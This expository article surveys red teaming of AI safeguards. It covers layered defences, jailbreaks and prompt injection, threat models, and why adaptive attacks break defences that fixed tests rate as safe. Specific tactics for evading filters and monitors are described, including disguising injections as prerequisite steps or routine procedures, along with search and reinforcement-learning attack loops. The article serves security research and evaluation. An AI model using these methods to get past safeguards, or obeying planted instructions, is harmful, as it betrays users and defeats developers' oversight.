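# Repeated and adaptive red teaming of AI safeguards

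## What safeguards are and what a red team tests

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. In AI safety, the target is usually a model's safeguards, which are the measures its developer uses to stop it from giving harmful help or obeying an attacker. A large language model learns from text, and some of what it learns could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Its developer wants to help students and programmers without helping people who would misuse the model. No single safeguard does this well, so the large developers combine several, and red teams look for inputs that get past all of them.

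Red teams keep finding ways past safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of red teaming at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) said the team there had broken every model it had tried. A developer therefore learns little from a plain pass or fail. It matters more how much work an attack takes and whether a safeguard still holds a few months later.

### One request and the layers it meets

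Suppose a user asks a chatbot running on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, how to produce more of a dangerous toxin. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, describes the layers of safeguards the request would meet.

The first safeguard is the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests like this one, and trained it further on attempted jailbreaks so that it would keep refusing when a user pushes. On a test of severe biological requests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses, against 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain came with a small drop, from 0.989 to 0.978, in the score for answering harmless biology questions without needless refusal. (A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive, and every layer produces some.) The strength of refusal training is that the model can use the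 whole conversation to judge a request. But the same network also writes the answer, so a framing that makes a harmful request seem harmless to it also gets the request answered. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers it an open question whether this kind of training can reliably make models robust.

Suppose Astra starts to answer. Its inputs and outputs are monitored by classifiers, which are either separate models or detectors on the main model's internal activity, and which flag harmful content. A fast classifier checks only whether the messages concern biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Whatever it flags goes to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model compares the response with a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. Restricted lab help includes improving a method for growing a toxin, so the safety reasoner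 should block this answer. OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers, hoping that a trick that beats one will not automatically beat the other.

The main reason to use two classifiers instead of one good one is to save computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a similar two-stage design, explains that the first stage can flag a lot of innocent traffic because it only escalates exchanges and doesn't refuse them. It can therefore be a weak classifier that needs little computing. With some other optimisations, the design matched the robustness of an earlier classifier that examined whole exchanges, while adding less than a fifth as much computing.

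Another kind of detector monitors the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it produces text, rather than the text itself. Certain activation patterns tend to come before harmful output. When OpenAI's activation classifiers detect such a pattern in higher-risk uses of Astra, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either resumes or withholds the rest. This approach is useful because disguising the wording of a request doesn't necessarily disguise the activations. But the patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these detectors again for each one.

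Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe on the model's activations that screens all traffic first and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then decides whether to block, taking the probe's result into account. On most interfaces, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when a request is blocked. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a milder intervention: adding instructions to the model's prompt mid-conversation when a classifier detects that a user may be trying to generate spam or malware.

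These safeguards work mainly on the current conversation. An attacker can split a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless and spread them over many sessions or accounts. OpenAI includes this tactic in its threat modelling for cyberattacks. Only a review of patterns over time has much chance of catching it. OpenAI puts accounts that pass a risk threshold through deeper automated review, and sometimes human review. It can then add monitoring, restrict the account, or ban it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the monitors also take in more context for high-risk users, and the model refuses a broader range of their requests. *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the governance research centre GovAI, describes the simplest trigger for closer review, which is a user repeatedly setting off the input filter.

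This slow outer layer may matter more for the toxin question than it seems to. OpenAI worries less about one bad answer slipping past one layer because it hypothesizes that a would-be poisoner needs repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, each of which is another chance to get caught. Repeated attempts to find a jailbreak carry the same risk. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint testing with two government institutes, in which the British testers worked with account bans switched off. Towards the end, an attack that evaded every monitor took so many flagged attempts to develop that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user along the way. Bans offer less protection if the user can simply open another account.

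Developers also control who can use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programs that give vetted biologists and security researchers looser safeguards than the public gets. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* calls such controls access safeguards, to distinguish them from system safeguards like those in the toxin example. It also includes a third category, maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time.

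### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a model might be trained not to reveal how detective novels end. A user asks it to write the murderer's letter home from prison, signed with a full name. If the model writes the letter, the request is a jailbreak. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, in which one method works on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies compares them to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to getting a model to say something rude once.

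In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that a model reads, to make the model act against the user's intent. For example, a user asks an AI agent to find a good onion soup recipe, and one of the web pages contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reader to recommend a certain brand of stock cube. The agent recommends it, and the user, who typed nothing improper, may never find out. OpenAI calls this "indirect" injection and reserves "direct" for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, which is similar to a jailbreak.

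In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses and acts on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI, the testers found two ordinary software flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

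The distinction has a practical side, because banning accounts does little against injection. The account belongs to the victim.

### What a threat model fixes

A threat model describes whom a safeguard should stop, and from doing what. It specifies the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and attack budget, meaning the queries, computing, money or expert hours the attacker may use. Without a threat model, a claim like "this model resists jailbreaks" has no definite meaning.

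The goal alone can greatly change the result. Davies reported that the institute's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on the biological requests that its developer had singled out for protection, and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. The same model would look solid to someone who read only the developer's biology results and hopeless to someone who followed the jailbreakers on social media.

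An attacker's access ranges from black-box, where the attacker sees only the system's responses, to white-box, where the attacker also has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and internal states. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access and can remove its guardrails. Grey-box access is between the two. For example, the four private firms that tested Astra could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, information that OpenAI does not show to ordinary users.

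Attackers differ not only in their access but also in what they know and how many calls they can make to the model. OpenAI's internal red team can read the company's safeguard policies and Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering, while an outsider has to guess at both. In one of its tests, Anthropic gives an automated attacker 400 calls to the model per session, a cap that a determined criminal doesn't have.

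Developers give testers these advantages deliberately because they help testers find weaknesses faster, but the results are then harder to interpret. A real attacker may be unable to reproduce a break that needed the monitor's private reasoning. A clean result after a week of testing is also weak evidence that the safeguards would withstand an adversary with a year. The AI Security Institute asks developers to include the threat model in the safeguard requirement. For example, a policy that forbids users to carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so, with the threat actors and assumptions stated explicitly.

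Many researchers skip this step. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) relays the complaint that jailbreak researchers don't state their threat models and pursue small gains in attack success rate without checking whether a web search would have turned up the same material.

### From war games to language models

The term "red team" comes from military exercises. In Cold War planning games, a red team played the Soviet side and tried to defeat the plans of its own country's officers. The idea later spread to computer security, where an organisation hires specialists to break into its network as a criminal would and then report how they did it. The specialists and the organisation agree beforehand on rules of engagement, which cover scope and legal protection, and they follow a disclosure procedure for who is told about a flaw and when.

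AI developers adopted the term "red teaming" from security faster than they adopted its practices. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on security red teaming. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the preparatory stages that are routine for security teams. They conclude that AI red teaming should become a branch of the security profession. Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from software, and that imposing the wrong structure early would stifle a young field. The CAISI episode supports merging the two fields, because the attack needed both software flaws and an AI weakness.

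Software bugs can usually be fixed, often with a small change to the code, but the opponents are right that many weaknesses of AI models have no such fix. Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, and Sinha and colleagues judge that defences have made little progress since. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks on ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but this did not remove agents' general susceptibility to hidden instructions. More than a year later, roughly one in 500 indirect injections still succeeded against Astra in OpenAI's own automated tests.

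Ordinary computing also has a few flaws that cannot be fixed. Spectre is a family of flaws in the design of modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which routes traffic across the internet, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers patch known exploits, make new ones harder to develop and add defences around the weak part. AI developers are in much the same position. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model built on deep learning, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

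### A single audit and repeated testing

If no repair is final, the timing of tests matters. An audit assesses a system once, usually just before release. In repeated testing, the red team attacks, the developer strengthens the safeguards, and the red team attacks the new version. OpenAI and the UK institute worked this way from May to August 2025, meeting roughly every week, and the testers filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work like this can go deeper than one-off evaluations before a launch. An audit that relies on a fixed set of old attacks tends to make the defence look stronger than it is. Even a thorough audit goes out of date, because the model, the safeguards and the attackers' methods all change afterwards.

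The recent history of Claude Fable shows how quickly safeguards can change. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards tuned to be cautious. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. Within about three weeks, a jailbreak came to light that was serious enough to prompt US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on July 1 that a new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

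Anthropic then updated the model itself, releasing Fable 5.1 on September 1 with revised cyber safeguards that let any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. Five months after Fable's launch, an audit done at launch would have covered a model two versions old, behind safeguards that Anthropic had since changed at least three times. Some of those changes closed holes, but loosening a filter may open one. A new model may also open one, because nobody can assume it will refuse everything the old model refused.

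Attackers find new methods even when the developer changes nothing. The AI Security Institute lists new ways around safeguards as one of the outside developments that can change what users get from an existing model. Davies has seen this from the attacking side, where the institute's own team responded with more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress.

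## Why tests with fixed attacks overstate safety

A static evaluation runs a fixed set of attacks against a defence and counts how many succeed. The attacks usually come from earlier research and are not tailored to the defence under test. Such a test takes few resources to run, and anyone can repeat it. Its score usually improves when a developer adds a safeguard, but it can improve greatly even if the safeguard is still easy to break.

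### The best attack is the one that counts

Let s(a, D) be the success of an attack a against a defence D, meaning the share of some list of harmful goals that the attack achieves. Attackers don't pick attacks at random. They try things until something works, and then they use the thing that worked. So the vulnerability of a defence is the success of the best attack on it:

V(D) = max s(a, D), over all attacks a in A

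Here A is the set of every attack that is feasible under the threat model, including the ones nobody has thought of yet.

A fixed test set contains only some members of A. The best attack in the set can't beat the best attack in A, so the test gives only a lower bound on V(D). Suppose a hundred old jailbreaks all achieve the same 2% of the goals, and a jailbreak that nobody has written yet would achieve 90%. The vulnerability is then 90%, but the test result is 2% and would stay there even if the tester added a thousand more jailbreaks of the old kind.

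A static test can show that a new defence is broken if an old attack beats it, but if every old attack fails, the tester has learned only about those attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described the same asymmetry: an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that none exists.

Tests with fixed attacks also overstate safety because defenders can see the test set. A filter that blocked only the exact strings in a public collection of jailbreaks would get a perfect score on that collection but protect nobody. A model trained on examples from the same collection has a milder form of the same problem. In most of machine learning, fitting the known cases too closely still does some good because new cases closely resemble old ones, but attackers look for cases that differ.

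The alternative to a fixed attack is an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can start again. Athalye and colleagues also recommend choosing the best attack separately for each test case. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the cases, either one alone scores 50%, but an attacker who has both scores 100%.

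The success rate of an adaptive attack is still only a lower bound on how often attackers can break a safeguard, since a cleverer attacker may do better, but it tends to be a much higher bound than fixed attacks give.

### Image classifiers went through this first

Researchers learned this on image classifiers. To find tiny changes to an image that fool a classifier, attackers typically compute the gradient, which gives the direction of change in each pixel that would most increase the classifier's error. They change the pixels slightly in that direction, compute the gradient again and repeat, often thousands of times.

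Many defences worked by disrupting the gradient, which attackers use to find images that fool a classifier. Those images still existed, but the usual method no longer found them. Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness even against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the threat model each defence's designers had chosen.

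One of the broken defences randomly resized each picture and padded its edges before classifying it. The strongest attack its designers tried left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack covering more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random resizings.

Another defence converted pixel values into discrete steps, so that attacks had no gradient to follow. Its designers also trained the classifier on attacks, and measured 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and reduced accuracy to 30%. A classifier trained the same way without the steps kept about 50% accuracy. The steps had made the classifier easier to fool, because they weakened the attack used in training.

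Two of the nine defences were as robust as claimed. Both trained the classifier on adversarial pictures, and neither was claimed to be perfect. Their accuracy under attack was 47% and 15%.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is a black-box attack doing better than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker has strictly more information. Other researchers began to use the list as a fixed test, taking a defence's robustness to be real if it showed none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, pointed out that the signs don't cover every case, so a defence can pass and still be vulnerable.

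*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences that came with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen of the recent top-conference defences they selected, using only well-known tools and simpler attacks than the defenders had tried. Often the defenders had reused an "adaptive" attack that broke someone else's defence without working out how to change it, so it wasn't adapted to their own.

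### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, they mostly went back to fixed lists of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation as strictly worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient-based methods and a public competition with more than 500 participants. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

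Three of the twelve defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks off untrusted text with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. Attack success rates against both were as low as 1% with the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel. Automated search raised the rates above 95%. A common trick was to present the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this trick, because the malicious action appears to serve that request. The third defence, RPO, adds a prompt optimised to stop jailbreaks. Attacks on it succeeded 98% of the time with reinforcement learning and 96% with gradients.

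Another three defences train the model on attacks. MetaSecAlign's designers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The search attack succeeded every time against StruQ, which is meant to stop injected text from dictating the model's output, and against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. Schwinn and Geisler had already reached 100% against Circuit Breakers by making three changes to the attack its designers had used in testing, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). An earlier case is R2D2, a model trained against one well-known attack, which appends an optimised string to the request. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) found that R2D2 was very sensitive to prompts containing worked examples, and they used such prompts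 to break it completely.

Four defences are filters, separate models that check for injections. The search attack, which had access to each filter's confidence score, succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. It succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard. The successful injections often read like routine office procedures, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate ones.

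The last two defences depend on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't return the key, the text has presumably hijacked it. The attackers wrote text that let the model repeat the key but redefined its task, and the model then did the attackers' task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same actions appear in both runs. A search attack that used no information about how MELON works succeeded 76% of the time. Given a description of MELON, the attacker found injections that cause no malicious actions when the request looks like the harmless one, and the success rate rose to 95%.

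Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the twelve defences by these figures, because they mostly kept each defence's own benchmark and the attacks differ. A fairer comparison is possible for the seven external defences they tested on AgentDojo with the same agents and search attack. The fixed attack in that comparison is a single standard template.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
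|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The clearest example is GPT-5 Mini with no defence. The fixed template never worked on it, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of the scenarios. Anyone who relied on the template alone would have called the undefended model perfectly safe, and would have credited any defence added to it with a perfect score.

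The 1% attack success rate for Spotlighting comes from pairing it with MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted the attack template. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting only reduced the template's success rate from 30% to 28%. So some of these defences had little effect even on the static test.

Some of the defences did help. PIGuard cut the search attack's success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71%, although the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences add no robustness. That seems a little too strong, because Spotlighting lowered the rate for GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. This drop may be weak evidence, though, since they ran only one search on each of 80 scenarios and results varied a lot between runs. They expect that a bigger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

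They also left out one family of defences. In a "plan-then-execute" design, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't change which actions it takes. The attack would necessarily have failed against this design in most of the chosen scenarios, but such agents can't do tasks where the next step depends on what they read.

### Other tests of the same gap

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result some months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, using 100 injection cases. Each defence's adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time. The original injections worked on the undefended Llama agent 9% of the time, far less often than the adaptive attacks worked on it with defences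 in place.

Zhan and colleagues adapted their attack to evade a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and attack strings optimised piece by piece tend to be gibberish with very high perplexity. The filter caught 65% of such strings. When they switched to a method that builds the string from left to right and keeps it readable, the filter caught 1%. Against a detector trained to recognise injections, they optimised strings both to hijack the agent and to look harmless to the detector. The detection rate on the Vicuna agent fell from 61% to 1%.

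These attackers had major advantages, including white-box access to both the agent and the defence. The models were small and already old at the time, and each defence was tested on its own.

Later tests found smaller gaps between static and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which used another small model, Qwen3-4B, adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against defences that had held static attacks to low success rates, including PIGuard and MELON. That figure may be too high, because the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, while the static ones ran on 420. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its injections, found that PIGuard cut the success rate of static attacks to zero on every model tested. It also found that adaptive attacks brought success rates back to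 "nontrivial levels" against most defences that had suppressed the static attack. The size of the gap evidently depends on the model and the attacker's skill.

Adaptive attacks sometimes do worse than fixed ones. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind's Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried three attack methods on eight defences, once with attacks optimised on the undefended model and once with attacks optimised on the defended one. The adaptive version did as well or better in 16 of the 24 combinations and worse in the other eight. They suspect something like obfuscated gradients, where the defence makes the feedback too noisy for the search to find good attacks, although such attacks exist and the search finds them easily on the undefended model. Because V(D) is a maximum over *all* attacks, a tester should run both the fixed attacks and the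 adaptive ones and report whichever does best.

### Whether adaptation matters or only persistence

A sceptic could fairly object that these comparisons don't separate the effect of adapting from the effect of trying more often. The fixed template gets one try per scenario, while the search attack gets up to 800. Perhaps any attack would eventually succeed with 800 tries, even without adapting.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the two. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. In one scenario, the defender handles reviews of a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the rebuttal and tries to slip in a forged change to a reviewer's score. The attacker reads each response and tries again, for up to 15 rounds, while the defender sees each attempt in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. Claude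 Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 battles.

If the test had stopped after the first round, the attack success rates would have been 0% for Opus, 0% for GPT-5.4 and 1% for Gemini. After 15 rounds they were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising.

As a control on three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave two attackers the same limit of 15 attempts. One could see its own earlier attempts and the defender's responses, while the other had no memory of them. The attacker with memory won 13 of 36 battles, and the one without won none. Persistence alone was therefore not enough in this test, though the numbers are small.

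When replayed word for word, the inputs from 62 successful attacks worked 67% of the time against the model they were developed on and 12% of the time against the other two models. This drop probably explains much of what goes wrong in static evaluation, because public test sets consist largely of attacks found on other models. Transfer also differed by direction. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

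Average rates also hid large differences between scenarios, so a model's average doesn't show how well it resists an attacker with a specific goal. Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, but in a larger follow-up of a scenario about protecting a password, Opus gave the password away in 30 of 60 battles and GPT-5.4 in 6. Gemini gave it away in only 3, but lost 26 of 60 battles in the forged-review scenario, where Opus lost none.

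Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Successful forged reviews fell from 13 in 45 to none, but password leaks stayed at 18 in 45. A static test made up only of forged reviews would have made the defense look completely effective.

The defender in this set-up does not remember earlier rounds, which favours the attacker. When the defender could remember them, the attacker's success rate on a set of three scenarios fell from 57% to 31%. But a real attacker can often get the same advantage by opening a new session.

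### The objection that no attacker has unlimited resources

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power. Real attackers have limited budgets, so a developer might reasonably ask why a safeguard should have to withstand an attacker stronger than any real one.

They reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, and that the resources needed to break it are a separate matter. Security researchers have long assumed that the enemy knows the system and has ample computing power, so that a test reflects the strength of the defence rather than the tester's effort. They do allow for defences that rest on real computational difficulty, as encryption does, but a defence that a cluster of ordinary chips can break in a day doesn't qualify. Athalye and colleagues had earlier written that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one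 second.

That is right for an attack that takes ten seconds, but much less obviously right for one that takes ten weeks. Developers such as OpenAI aim only to make attacks slow and expensive, and a test that ignores time and money can't show whether they have succeeded. The formula can account for this because the threat model includes the attack budget, which limits which attacks count as feasible. But that budget has to reflect what real attackers can spend, rather than what the tester chose to spend.

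The argument hardly matters for these defences, because breaking them didn't take unlimited resources. Where the search attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and the model. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at under $10. Participants in the competition weren't told which defences they faced, or whether they faced any, yet together they beat every challenge.

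The objection is stronger when it is about access rather than money. Zhan and colleagues needed the model's weights, and the search attack on the filters used the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider might not see. An attacker who sees only the agent's replies may well succeed less often than in those tests.

However, the range of feasible attacks keeps growing. Google DeepMind's Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that the attacks in static injection tests had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025. They built an automated attacker and ran it on 100 new scenarios, with Google's external defences switched off. Over the first 150 queries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when three older Gemini models powered the attacker, but in 87% when Argon itself did. That fell to 66% once the Argon-powered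 attacker had used its full budget of at most 320 queries. The defender was the same throughout, so its perfect score against the older attackers overstated its safety against a better one.

### What fixed tests and weak filters are still good for

Fixed tests are still in use. The industry consortium MLCommons has a benchmark of selected jailbreaks, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) presents such benchmarks as support for deployment decisions and emerging governance requirements. It emphasises a reproducible procedure, so that a difference between two scores reflects the systems and not how the test was run. Adaptive attacks are poorly suited to such comparisons, because each defence faces different attacks and the results depend heavily on who is attacking. A fixed set is fine for comparing systems on known attacks and for finding known attacks that still work, but a low score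 does not show that V(D) is low.

Adaptive testing is also still patchy. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes it as limited in scope for agents that browse the web. One web-agent defence's designers had tested it against a single fixed instruction aimed at their guard model. Tramèr and colleagues had criticised roughly the same shortcut six years earlier.

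Weak filters are still worth using. Nasr and colleagues beat every filter they tried, but they still call filters useful for stopping unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. Many people who misuse a chatbot will paste in something they found online, and a fixed test is a reasonable guide to how a filter handles those attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also accepts such defences as one layer among several, but says they guarantee nothing against an attacker who adapts. Adding more filters has limits, since Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of them.

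Some narrow filters may do much better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model behind nine different defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was ordinary application code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That result comes from one attacker, so it is only a lower bound on the leak rate. A plausible reason for the filter's success is that a program can search for a known secret. This method won't work for most jailbreaks, because nobody can list in advance every sentence that would help a poisoner.

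OpenAI's joint testing with the British institute suggested that a filter that misses some jailbreaks can also help detect attackers, who can lose their accounts over failed attempts. This works less well against prompt injection, because the attacker can practice on a private copy of a similar agent and send the victim only an attack that worked.

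## How programs and people search for new attacks

The model in the earlier example won't reveal how detective novels end. An attacker who wants the murderer's name might write five requests, keep the one whose reply comes closest to naming someone, and write new versions of it. Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as this loop: propose candidates, score them against the target, select the most promising, update whatever produces the candidates, and repeat. A person can run the loop by hand or use a program to run it thousands of times.

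Attack methods differ in how they generate candidate attacks and in what information they need from the target to score them. Nasr and colleagues sort the methods into four families: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and human red teaming.

### Four ways to run the loop

Gradient methods adapt attacks on image classifiers to text, using gradients to find changes to the prompt that make the harmful answer more probable. The attacker needs white-box access, or at least access to the gradients. These methods work less well on text than on images because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. The attacker has to switch to the nearest real token (a word or piece of a word), and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, about 256,000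 in all, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable. They used a gradient attack against only one of the twelve defences they studied, and they generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model trained on the results of its own attempts. In the version Nasr and colleagues built, the model sends the target a candidate attack, reads the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It goes through 32 such sessions on each test case, and training shifts its weights towards the attempts that scored best. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights, but the scores in these experiments relied on the probabilities the target assigned to particular words, which someone who sees only the replies doesn't have.

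This kind of training stalls if every attempt fails equally badly, because there is no better attempt to reinforce. Against Data Sentinel, the defence with the hidden key, scores stayed low until the attacker found a few partial successes, then rose quickly. The attacker can also learn to raise its score without breaking the defence. In the tests on StruQ, it could choose the phrase it had to make the target say, and it learned to repeat a string of characters many times. Language models tend to continue a repetition, so the score rose, but this wasn't evidence of a weakness in StruQ. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to exclude cases like this.

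Search methods improve a pool of candidate attacks without changing the attacker model's weights. Some branch out from promising attempts. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues used is evolutionary: Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a sample of earlier attempts with their results and writes eight new ones. The program stores the best attempts in separate groups by length and diversity, so that one successful idea doesn't take over the pool. These methods need only the target's visible behaviour and a second model to judge progress. But every step requires a call to a large model, and two runs on the same target can turn out very differently.

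People propose far fewer candidates than programs do, but often better ones. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) notes that people discovered several strategies that automated methods don't naturally arrive at, such as spreading an attack over many turns of conversation. These strategies worked on many models. But people often miss the unnatural-looking strings that white-box programs find, and human testers are expensive and vary enormously in skill. Programs need more explicit directions than people do. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), instructions for automated attackers tend to assign a role and a harmful goal, prescribe a format for inputs and outputs, and often include worked examples.

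### How much a reply gives away

For their search attack, Nasr and colleagues used a critic model that read the target's output and rated each attempt from 1 to 10. They decided against recording only whether an attempt worked, because a yes-or-no score can't separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and the program would in effect be searching at random.

Feedback on partial progress can greatly shorten a search. A thief who can tell only whether a four-dial combination lock has opened needs about 5,000 tries on average to find the right one of 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief needs at most 40 tries.

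Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to quantify this for language models. Let I be the mutual information between a reply and whatever the attacker is trying to find out, which is the number of bits that one reply gives away. Let ε be the risk of failure that the attacker will accept. They argue that the number of queries N must satisfy

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

For a 1% risk of failure, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6. An attacker who gets 0.1 bits from each reply would need about 66 queries, and one who gets 0.01 bits would need about 660.

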